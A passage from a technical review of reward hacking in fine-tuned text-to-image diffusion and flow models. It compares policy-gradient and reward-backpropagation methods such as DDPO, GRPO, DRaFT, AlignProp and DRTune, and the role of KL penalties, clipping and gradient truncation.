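A policy gradient can also reach such a picture if images with part of the flaw score slightly higher than images without it, as a mouse with cat-like fur presumably does. Experiments would have to show how many flaws in real reward models can be approached in small steps like this.

### DDPO ignoring its prompts

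Clark and colleagues left open whether DDPO's pictures had collapsed by the end of its run on the aesthetic predictor. Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on the same reward for longer. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with 45 common animal names as prompts, for 250 epochs of 512 reward queries, or 128,000 pictures. By the end, the model ignored the prompts completely and made similar pictures for every animal, even though DDPO doesn't use the reward's gradient. Deng and colleagues don't report when in the run this began.

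Deng and colleagues also trained their own method, PRDP (Proximal Reward Difference Prediction), which uses neither the reward's gradient nor a policy gradient. PRDP generates pairs of pictures for the same prompt and trains the generator by regression to satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{chain}_a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chain}_a)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{chain}_b)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chain}_b)} = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}.$$

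A generator that satisfies this for every pair is the penalised optimum $p^*$. With $\beta = 0.1$, PRDP ignored its prompts just as DDPO did and reached a higher aesthetic score. With $\beta = 10$, it still improved the aesthetic score over the untuned model, and its pictures kept matching their prompts. Scores on HPSv2 and PickScore, which Deng and colleagues used only to check the results against other rewards, rose as they strengthened the penalty. Two quite different algorithms therefore failed in the same way when the reward dominated, as the theory predicts.

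Their values of $\beta$ don't correspond to those in the example, however. In the formula, $\beta = 10$ would make a picture that scores two points higher only 22% more likely, far too little to explain the improvement. Their published code averages the log-ratios over the 50 denoising steps instead of adding them, so a setting of 10 in the code corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula.

DDPO didn't damage its pictures in every run. When Deng and colleagues used it to train a generator on HPSv2 for 51,200 pictures, with prompts such as "A painting of a deer", the score rose from 0.2855 to 0.3398, and they judged the pictures much better than the untuned model's. HPSv2 takes in the prompt as well as the picture, so a generator that ignored its prompts would presumably score lower.

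With more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO produced irrelevant pictures or plain noise. The score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.2685 for the untuned model to 0.2464, so this wasn't reward hacking. Deng and colleagues think DDPO's per-prompt averages were the cause, since each prompt came up only about five times in the whole run.

### GRPO on flow models

GRPO makes a group of pictures for the same prompt and turns each picture's score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then makes the same kind of clipped update as DDPO, with or without a KL penalty. Flow models normally sample without adding noise, so Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, the two main versions of GRPO for these models, add random noise at each step so that the step has a probability.

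He and colleagues used GRPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards that a program can check. One measures how accurately the picture renders the text in the prompt. The other, GenEval, uses object detectors to check the number, colour and position of the requested objects. GARDO is their proposed remedy. HPSv3 is a later preference model in the HPSv2 family, and diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of pictures in a group:

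| Training reward | Method | Steps | Score on training reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | untuned | | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| text | GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| text | GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| text | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
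| GenEval | GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, GRPO hacked both rewards. The trained score rose steeply while HPSv3, PickScore and diversity all fell, and the pictures became noisy with blurred backgrounds. The penalised runs kept their quality but had gained less on the training reward after the same number of steps, so the penalty may have prevented hacking or only delayed it.

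GARDO changes the penalty and the advantage in three ways:

1. It penalises only the roughly 10% of pictures that the training reward ranks far above where the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward rank them.
2. It resets the reference model to the current generator whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a fixed number of updates.
3. It multiplies positive advantages by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a good picture counts for more if it is also unusual.

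The formula for $p^*$ suggests that the reset alone would only postpone the damage. If training converges before each reset, every round multiplies the distribution by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds at strength $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$. In the example, five rounds at $\beta = 1$ would raise the flawed picture's share of the samples from 0.1% to 96%. GARDO's text run is mildly consistent with this, as its text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

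GARDO's results at 600 and 2,000 steps are still evidence against the strongest version of the view, because its pictures were much better than plain GRPO's at nearly the same training score. But GARDO also uses two other reward models to identify pictures whose scores may be unreliable, so in effect it pursues a different objective. In a smaller change that used no extra information, He and colleagues stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that had turned tiny score differences between similar pictures into large advantages. On the text reward, this raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and diversity from 18.15 to 19.37, and lowered the text score by only 0.01.

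### A fault in the clipping

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace part of GRPO's reward hacking to its clipping. If $\Delta$ is how far training has moved the centre of a step's bell curve, $s$ the width of the curve and $z$ the step's random draw, the logarithm of the probability ratio is, up to the sign convention for $\Delta$,

$$\log \rho = -\frac{|\Delta|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta \cdot z}{s}.$$

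The first term is never positive, so the ratios tend to fall below 1 and seldom reach the upper limit $1 + \varepsilon$. For Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues counted no cases at all above that limit. So the clipping never restrained updates toward pictures that scored well. (A true probability ratio averages exactly 1 over samples from the old model. The lower average that they measured probably comes from code that averages the logarithm over the latent's dimensions.)

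Their fix, GRPO-Guard, removes the first term, rescales the second so that its spread is similar at every step, and evens out the size of the gradient across steps. The reward stays the same and there is no KL penalty. They compared runs of equal length, and measured damage with a "gold score", the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and a third preference model called UnifiedReward, relative to 1 for the untuned generator:

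| Generator and method | Training reward | Training score, original | Training score, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, original | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
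| Flux.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, DanceGRPO | text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The training scores in each row are nearly equal, but the gold scores differ, in two rows by more than 0.1. Wang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, so clipping may not account for the whole difference. Either way, the gold scores depended on how the optimiser used the same reward model, which is inconsistent with the view that only the reward matters, at least for runs of this length.

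The reward model still matters a great deal. With GRPO-Guard, Stable Diffusion 3.5's images on GenEval lost about a tenth of their gold score, and Wang and colleagues concede that better clipping can't remove reward hacking caused by the reward model.

The PickScore row also shows how a cross-reward check can miss collapse. Plain Flow-GRPO raised the gold score by 16%, but the faces in its pictures were nearly identical across random seeds and the bodies had distorted proportions. All three models behind the gold score evaluate one picture at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety.

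One of their comparisons supports the idea that raising the reward faster brings the damage sooner. TempFlow-GRPO, a scheme from earlier work that changes how much each denoising step counts, raised the text reward much faster than plain Flow-GRPO, and the gold score began its sharp fall much earlier. Both are policy-gradient methods, so neither run used the reward's gradient.

### Training past the useful point

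ReDiF rewards a generator for making pictures similar to a slower generator's. This reward is less open to collapse, because a generator that made the same picture every time would score badly. But Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that the reward keeps rising after image quality has stopped improving, and they extended a Stable Diffusion 1.5 run past its planned length to see what happened.

They expect the generator to drift in directions the encoders can't detect once the reward can't improve in other ways. They decided when to stop based on FID on held-out data, not the reward. FID is a statistical distance between two sets of images. The planned runs lasted only 400 policy updates.

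Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, come closest to stating this view. Their method trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with a policy gradient and a second network that predicts the final score from the noisy latent. They found that the generator hacked human-preference rewards by falling back on a few styles, colours and templates. The hacking was usually worse with rewards that a program can check, where the generator dropped or simplified backgrounds and repeated the same structures.

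Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at comparable scores the hacking looked much the same in both kinds of run. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes the timescale of the optimisation. The idealised optimiser's penalised and unpenalised runs likewise pass through the same generators.

Liang and colleagues describe the finding in one sentence and give no scores, so it deserves caution. It also applies only to penalised runs that reach a high reward. A strong enough penalty stops the score from rising that far, which is presumably how PRDP kept its prompts at $\beta = 10$. The results from He and colleagues don't test the claim, because their penalised GenEval run ended at 0.81 and they list no unpenalised run at that score.

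Liang and colleagues found that adding a second reward helped more than the penalty did. Training on GenEval and a human-preference score together kept the requested objects and produced richer scenes. It delayed the hacking and made it milder, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early.

### What a later arrival is worth

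Training runs are finite, so a method that takes much longer to reach a bad optimum may never reach it in practice. With a budget of 50,000 pictures, a developer using DDPO might stop well before the collapse that Deng and colleagues saw by 128,000 pictures. A slower method also gives people more time to check the pictures. At the speeds that Prabhudesai and colleagues measured, a developer who checked once an hour would have had more than 20 chances to stop DDPO before it reached a score that AlignProp reached in under an hour.

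This advantage is easy to copy, though. A developer using direct backpropagation can save the generator every few updates or lower the learning rate, and still use far less computing time than DDPO needs. If both methods pass through the same generators, they can both reach the same best one, and the slow method only makes it harder to miss. Finding that generator still takes a measure of quality that the training reward hasn't corrupted. Tighkhorshid and colleagues could use FID because they had reference pictures as a target, but a developer training on human preference usually has only people's judgements and other reward models.

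Delaying the damage is more useful if the score still rises as fast. GRPO-Guard's text run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 came close to this. After 480 steps, its text score was 0.93, against 0.94 for plain Flow-GRPO, and its gold score had fallen by 1%, against 12% for Flow-GRPO.

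## The view that the route of the gradient and missing restraints do the damage

If the usual settings of direct backpropagation cause the early hacking, a developer could keep the reward gradient, change those settings, and get better pictures at the same reward score. The settings are how far back along the denoising chain the gradient goes, whether the sampler adds noise, and whether anything keeps the generator close to its pretrained state.

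### Opposite findings on the truncation length

The truncation length $K$ is the setting that researchers have varied most, and the two groups that introduced DRaFT and AlignProp came to opposite conclusions about it. Both fine-tuned on HPSv2. The table multiplies DRaFT's scores by ten to match AlignProp's scale:

| Truncation length | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
| untuned model | 2.70 | 2.74 |
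| $K = 1$ | 3.47 | 2.91 |
| $K = 5$ | 3.50 | |
| $K = 10$ | 3.43 | 3.14 |
| $K = 30$ | 3.12 | |
| $K = 50$ (full chain) | 3.03 | collapsed within two epochs |
| random, 0 to 50 | | 3.30 |

With DRaFT, short backpropagation paths scored best, and the score fell sharply somewhere between 10 and 30 steps. With AlignProp, backpropagating through one step ($K = 1$) gave the smallest gain, and a random number of steps, averaging about 25, gave the largest. The two results agree only that backpropagating through the whole chain every time works badly.

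Clark and colleagues attribute their result to exploding gradients. If the matrix for each denoising step enlarged the gradient by 10%, the gradient would grow 2.4-fold over 9 steps and 107-fold over 49.

They also measured the angle between the $K = 1$ gradient and the gradients for longer paths, and found that the two were nearly at right angles once $K$ exceeded 30. This could mean that the early steps call for something quite different from the last step, but exploding gradients alone could produce it. For a given picture, the full gradient is a sum,

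$$g_{50} = g_1 + h,$$

where $h$ collects the contributions of the other 49 steps. Suppose that $h$ is ten times as long as $g_1$ and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine of the angle between $g_1$ and $g_{50}$ is then $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.1$, an angle of about 84 degrees. The last step's contribution is still in the sum, but the rest swamps it.

Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, should help if exploding gradients are the problem. Clark and colleagues clipped gradients in all their experiments and tested limits from 0.001 to 1,000 with PickScore as the reward. For the full chain, a loose limit impeded training and a tight one improved it substantially, though the full chain still did worse than short paths. For $K = 1$, the limit made almost no difference.

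The optimiser probably explains why a few huge gradients do lasting harm. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes, which with the usual settings covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. One gradient 100 times the normal size would cut the following steps to about 30% of their normal length. The excess in the average would take about 700 updates to halve, which is about a third of the 2,000 updates in DRaFT's small runs.

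### What could reconcile them

No experiment has varied one at a time the settings that differ between DRaFT and AlignProp, so the three plausible candidates that follow are inferences.

1. The learning rate. Prabhudesai and colleagues used 0.001. Clark and colleagues used 0.0002 for their HPSv2 runs and lowered it as training went on, to a tenth of that by the end.
2. Clipping. Prabhudesai and colleagues don't mention any.
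3. Training length. Clark and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates of 16 pictures each. AlignProp's scores come from 100 epochs, and the paper doesn't give the number of updates in an epoch.

The first two could explain why the full chain failed in different ways. With clipping and a low learning rate, exploding gradients would mostly waste updates, and the score would rise slowly, as it did for DRaFT. Without clipping and with a learning rate at least five times higher, each bad update would move the weights further, and the generator could soon stop following the prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues interpret their collapse as over-optimisation, but they don't report the reward at that point. If it hadn't risen, the collapse was a training failure rather than reward hacking.

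Too little training is the most likely reason for AlignProp's poor result at $K = 1$. DRaFT's $K = 1$ run finished well above AlignProp's best score, so a short path can reach high rewards with enough training. But training length can't fully explain the result, because Clark and colleagues found that learning was also faster per update with short paths. The high learning rate may also have hurt AlignProp's $K = 1$ run.

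### Passing the gradient around the network

In *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) later compared all these methods under one set of hyperparameters and introduced DRTune, a method from several of the people who built HPSv2. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method for two hours on four A100 GPUs, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a clip of 0.1. Under these conditions, backpropagating through the full chain failed to learn at all. The gradient grew rapidly once $K$ reached about 15, which fits the drop that Clark and colleagues saw between 10 and 30.

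DRTune gets rid of the growth with one change. In a sampling step

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) + c_t z,$$

the latent $x_t$ affects the next latent directly, through $a_t$, and also through the network. The derivative is therefore $a_t I + b_t\,\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$, and the second part is the matrix that causes the trouble. DRTune treats the network's input as a constant, which leaves only the number $a_t$. The chain of matrices becomes a chain of numbers. For DDIM, $a_t = \alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t$, so the product telescopes and the update becomes

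$$\nabla_\theta r \approx -\sum_{t} \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\right) \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Every step now receives the same reward gradient, taken at the finished picture and weighted by how much the noise-to-signal ratio falls in that step. Because the steps no longer depend on one another, DRTune can train five steps spread evenly over the chain and skip the backward pass for the rest. It also ends the chain early with a one-step prediction, as ReFL does.

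Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each reward. Their asymmetry measure compares a picture with its mirror image, so lower is better:

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL-10 | one of the last 10 | 39.18 | 0.2488 | 9.59 | 0.751 |
| ReFL-20 | one of the last 20 | 39.43 | 0.2491 | 9.91 | 0.733 |
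| DRaFT-LV | the last | 39.02 | 0.2477 | 9.62 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT-10 | the last 10 | 37.62 | 0.2456 | 8.32 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | random number, up to 50 | 34.04 | 0.2297 | 6.63 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | 5 across the chain | 40.63 | 0.2492 | 10.36 | 0.055 |

AlignProp came last on every reward, partly because its long backward passes left time for fewer updates. When Wu and colleagues added DRTune's change to AlignProp, it reached a similar reward in about half as many iterations.

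Short gradient paths miss the early steps, which fix the layout. The asymmetry column shows that only DRTune learned to make symmetrical pictures. But on the preference rewards, DRTune barely beat ReFL, so short paths lose little when the reward responds mainly to style.

DRTune didn't stop the hacking. Its aesthetic score of 10.36 is higher than a person could have given on the predictor's 10-point scale. Wu and colleagues report that rewards computed by a neural network are very likely to be hacked, and that an over-optimised generator can score very high on aesthetics while its pictures get worse. They trained a larger generator, FDXL, on HPSv2.1 and relied on early stopping to avoid the problem. People preferred its pictures to those of the untuned SDXL 69% of the time, but the margin for photographs was among the smallest, which they suspect is due to a bias in the reward model.

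These runs also count against the idea that a deterministic chain is to blame. All the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs in the table used a DDPM sampler, which adds noise at every step, and the high aesthetic scores still appeared. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' ablation, AlignProp scored 2.97 with a noisy sampler and 3.30 with DDIM. That shows slower learning with the noisy sampler, but not whether the pictures were sounder at a given score.

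### Training the early steps of a flow model

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, make the strongest claim about short paths, which is that training only the late steps causes reward hacking. They argue that this happens because late steps set colour and texture, and reward models have exploitable biases in both. According to the paper, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones, and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas.

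Training the early steps with ReFL's method is hard because a one-step prediction from a very noisy latent is a blur. Their technique, Direct-Align, avoids the blur as follows:

1. Generate a finished latent $x_0$ without tracking gradients.
2. Draw noise $\epsilon$ and mix it in, to get $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$.
3. Run the network once on $x_t$.
4. Remove the noise again, using the network's estimate for a small share $\Delta\sigma$ of it and the known $\epsilon$ for the rest.
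5. Score the result and backpropagate through the single run of the network.

Written out, the recovered latent is

$$\frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t} = x_0 + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\big(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\big).$$

The reward model therefore receives the original picture plus a small multiple of the network's error, and the picture stays sharp even at high noise. The gradient with respect to the weights is $-(\Delta\sigma/\alpha_t)$ times the reward gradient at that picture times $\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial\theta$. Apart from the weight and the way it obtains $x_t$, this is the DRTune update. Both methods control which steps learn from the reward gradient. Unlike reward flattening, neither changes the gradient, so a flaw in the reward model can still reach the generator.

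Shen and colleagues tested Direct-Align on FLUX.1-dev, a large flow model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They ran their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and also DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last two score columns give the percentage of ratings in the top category, "Excellent":

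| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Realism, % | Overall, % | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 5.3 | |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 5.3 |

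Direct-Align trains the early steps, but people gave its pictures fewer top ratings than the untuned model's. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, did slightly better than Direct-Align. These results give little support to the claim that short gradient paths cause the hacking. The policy-gradient method ended with nearly the same training score as ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and its overall rating fell between theirs. PickScore and ImageReward rose for all four methods, so generators that people liked less than the original would have passed a cross-reward check.

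SRPO, the full method, does far better because it also changes the reward. It scores each picture twice with HPSv2.1, once with words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted look, and trains on the difference:

$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2),$$

where $f(x)$ is the reward model's summary of the picture and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are its summaries of the two prompts. A taste for reddish pictures that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. SRPO's ordinary HPSv2.1 score ended exactly where the untuned model's had started, so its success came from pursuing a different goal. It doesn't show that a better route makes the original goal safe to pursue. The method also trained toward realism, one of the qualities that the annotators rated.

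### Holding the generator back

DRaFT's only built-in restraint is weight decay, which pulls the generator weakly toward its pretrained state by shrinking the LoRA weights a little at each update. At the settings Clark and colleagues used for their small runs, 2,000 updates of decay would take about 8% off a weight that nothing else changed. They call the decay helpful but not critical.

They tested stronger restraints by training on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and using PickScore to check for overfitting. They compared three:

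1. LoRA scaling, which multiplies the trained weights by a number below 1 after training.
2. Early stopping, which uses a checkpoint from earlier in the same run.
3. A KL penalty during training, with a separate run for each strength.

LoRA scaling transferred best to PickScore. Clark and colleagues used it for their main model, which they trained on a mixture of rewards, and scaled the LoRA weights by 0.75. Wu and colleagues later scaled FDXL's LoRA weights by 0.7.

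The three restraints gave different PickScores at the same score on HPSv2, the training reward. This counts against the view that every method passes through the same generators, because the training score alone didn't determine how good the pictures were. Restraints can therefore improve what a developer gets for a given reward. The evidence is limited, though, because PickScore and HPSv2 are closely related and nobody asked people to judge these pictures.

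This test also used a weak form of the KL penalty. Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step, while DPOK sums the divergence over every step. DRaFT-LV takes its gradient from the last step, but the weights it changes act at all 50. When Clark and colleagues switched the LoRA weights on for only part of the chain, the images barely changed unless the weights were on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, and having them on early also mattered. A penalty at the last step therefore misses most of the drift, and a full KL penalty might have done better.

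Changes to the reward model, such as the 95% dropout that failed to prevent collapse, leave the generator as free to move as before.

### One formula for both families

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of these methods minimise the same kind of loss and differ mainly in how they estimate one quantity. The framework starts from the best generator under a KL penalty. At step $t$, the ideal distribution of latents is

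$$p^*_t(x_t) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref},t}(x_t)\; e^{V_t(x_t)/\beta},$$

where $V_t(x_t)$ is a value function that measures how good the final reward is likely to be from $x_t$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla \log p^*_t = \nabla \log p_{\mathrm{ref},t} + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V_t.$$

The left side is the score function of the ideal generator, "score" again in the statistician's sense. A diffusion network's noise estimate is this quantity up to a known factor. Fine-tuning therefore amounts to regression: train the network to output the pretrained score function plus a correction toward higher value. Writing $s$ for score functions, the common loss is

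$$\mathbb{E}\Big[C_1\Big(\big|s_\theta - (s_{\mathrm{ref}} + \gamma\hat\Psi)\big|^2 + C_2\,\big|s_\theta - s_{\mathrm{old}}\big|^2\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\Psi$ is the estimate of $\nabla V_t/\beta$, $s_{\mathrm{old}}$ comes from the model's weights before the current update, and $\gamma$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are coefficients that vary with the step. The first term contains the pull toward the pretrained model, and the second keeps each update small.

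ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching build $\hat\Psi$ from the reward's gradient, while DDPO, DPOK and GRPO build it from the reward's value multiplied by the sampler's noise. Lee and colleagues find that gradient methods that rely on one-step predictions have low variance but are badly biased at the noisy early steps, where the prediction is poor. They find that policy gradients are unbiased but get noisier toward the end of the chain. The full-chain reward gradient is also unbiased, so the bias comes from the shortcuts that make backpropagation practical.

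Researchers have adapted to these weaknesses by training each family where it works best. Backpropagation methods weight the late steps most heavily, while the better policy-gradient methods weight the early ones. Even with the same reward model, backpropagation could therefore distort mostly texture, and policy gradients mostly layout and content. This is an inference from how the methods weight the steps, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

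The formula also covers DRaFT, with $C_1$ proportional to $\beta$ and $\hat\Psi$ proportional to $1/\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the pull toward the pretrained model and leaves the reward term unchanged, which gives the published method.

Adjoint Matching (2024) comes from optimal control, the mathematics of how best to steer a system. The adjoint method carries the reward gradient back along the chain from the finished picture, which gives a value $a_t$ at each step that measures how the final outcome responds to that latent. Adjoint Matching then trains the network to match the correction $-a_t/\beta$. In Lee and colleagues' version of the formula, its $C_1$ doesn't contain $\beta$, so the pull toward the pretrained model never drops out. A smaller $\beta$ only makes the correction larger. Adjoint Matching thus uses the reward gradient while still aiming for the penalised optimum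 $p^*$. How much hacking remains should then depend on $\beta$, as it does for any method that reaches $p^*$.

Lee and colleagues used the framework to redesign several gradient methods. They replaced the gradient at a blurry prediction with the gradient at the finished picture, as DRTune and Direct-Align do, and moved weight back to the early steps. These better routes raised the reward much faster on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, at about the same distance from the pretrained model for a given reward. Additional checks suggest that the extra reward didn't come from more aggressive hacking, but Lee and colleagues say that their redesigns don't eliminate reward hacking.

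### Restraints within policy gradients

Policy-gradient researchers have made the same argument about late steps, but in confusing language. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) blame "reward backpropagation" for hacking, by which they mean giving every step the same final score, as in the AdaScope work. None of the methods they compare differentiates the reward model, so their results provide no direct evidence about DRaFT or ReFL.

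Shen and colleagues' method, SGPO, splits the denoising chain into three stages and rewards each differently. It gives early steps more reward for moving away from the starting noise, and middle steps the preference reward with a bonus for variety. In late steps, it reduces the reward if the predicted picture strays from the pretrained model's picture for the same prompt. This penalty restrains the model at the stage where Shen and colleagues locate the hacking.

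Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor and stopped each method at a score of about 6, which allows a comparison at nearly equal reward (a lower FID is better):

| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | FID | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
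| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

DDPO's variety and PickScore had already fallen at this modest score. DPOK, which has a KL penalty, kept nearly all of its variety and had a much lower FID, although its ImageReward score was worse than DDPO's. SGPO improved on the untuned model on both preference checks. Because the rewards were nearly equal, these differences are good evidence that restraints matter within one family of methods. It is less clear which part of SGPO's design produced its gains. In a separate ablation with PickScore as the reward, adding the late-stage restraint to the other two stages raised the aesthetic score only from 5.77 to 5.81, and text alignment from 0.241 to 0.244.

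## What head-to-head comparisons show

The three explanations predict different results for the same experiment. Suppose someone fine-tunes one generator by backpropagation and another with a policy gradient, stops both at the same reward score, and asks people to judge the pictures. The table gives each explanation's prediction, first for the published recipes and then as the two methods' settings become more alike:

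| Pictures compared at the same score | Reward gradient at fault | Reward model at fault | Settings at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published recipes | backpropagation worse | no difference | backpropagation worse |
| Same sampler, same trained steps | backpropagation worse | no difference | smaller difference |
| Same sampler, same steps, same KL penalty | backpropagation worse | no difference | no difference |

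Most published comparisons hold the number of images or the training time constant instead of the score, so they don't provide the data for even the top row of the table.

### Equal budgets in ReDiF

The ReDiF experiments are the most closely matched comparison of the two families. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a fast student generator to imitate a slow teacher, once with their policy gradient method and once by backpropagating the same reward. The reward compares the student's picture with the teacher's for the same prompt, using either the image encoder CLIP alone or an equal mix of CLIP, two newer encoders and LPIPS.

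They ran this on two tasks. On ImageNet-64, which consists of 64 × 64 pictures of labelled objects, the student cut 256 denoising steps to 8. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from 50 steps to 5. Both methods started from the same weights and used the same conditioning signals, the same batch size and the same number of passes over the data. The table gives FID against real images (lower is better), with the standard deviation across seeds:

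| Task and reward | Before training | Backpropagation | Policy gradient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 2.88 |
| ImageNet-64, four encoders | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 1.16 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 4.40 |
| COCO, four encoders | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 3.20 |

The policy gradient has the lower FID in every row. On COCO the gaps are at least four times the larger standard deviation, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet-64 with four encoders, the gap is smaller than the variation between the policy gradient's seeds. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 16 runs of each method.

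The measures of variety are less one-sided. Recall is the share of real pictures that resemble something the generator makes. On COCO with four encoders, it was 0.1911 for backpropagation and 0.1896 for the policy gradient, a difference well within the seed spread. Density, which measures how thickly the generated pictures fall among the real ones, was 0.6954 for backpropagation and 0.6301 for the policy gradient. Tighkhorshid and colleagues report higher Density for the policy gradient on COCO, but that holds only when the reward is CLIP alone.

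They also warn that the comparison measures several differences at once. The backpropagation runs used a deterministic chain and passed the gradient back only through as many of the last steps as fit in 80 GB of memory. This truncation could matter a great deal because a five-step student has to make up for a very coarse schedule, and its early steps set the layout. If those steps received no gradient, backpropagation could correct them only indirectly, through weights that all the steps share.

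On ImageNet-64 the two methods' training setups differed in other ways too. The policy gradient used a learning rate three times higher and a small KL penalty. The description of the backpropagation runs doesn't mention a KL penalty. The policy gradient also reused each batch for four updates, so it made 400 updates from 3,200 pictures. If backpropagation made one update per batch, it made only 100. The COCO runs are better matched, because both methods used the same learning rate and the policy gradient had no KL penalty.

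The comparison also doesn't hold the reward score equal between the two methods. The paper gives reward figures for the policy gradient but none for the backpropagation runs, so backpropagation's worse FID could mean that it raised the reward too little, or that it raised it past the point where the pictures were best. In the COCO run with CLIP, for example, backpropagation ended at an FID of 31.82, slightly worse than the untrained student's 31.45, and either explanation would fit. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose the length of training once for each task, using FID on held-out data. If they chose it on the policy gradient's runs, which seems likely, the length suited that method, and a faster method could already have trained past its best point.

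In one of their side experiments, they let the policy gradient's probability ratios move ten times further before clipping, using the four-encoder reward on ImageNet-64. FID rose from 18.96 in a fresh set of runs to 20.01, close to backpropagation's 19.76. On that task, the clip range mattered about as much as the choice between the two families, though all these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

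The looser clip did far more harm when Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained all the generator's weights instead of a LoRA. FID rose to 29.78, and the images from one of the two seeds lost much of their variety, with a Recall of 0.39 against 0.54 for the other. The researchers think LoRA provides some of the stability that would otherwise have to come from clipping. Both of their main arms used LoRA, so the backpropagation runs had that protection too.

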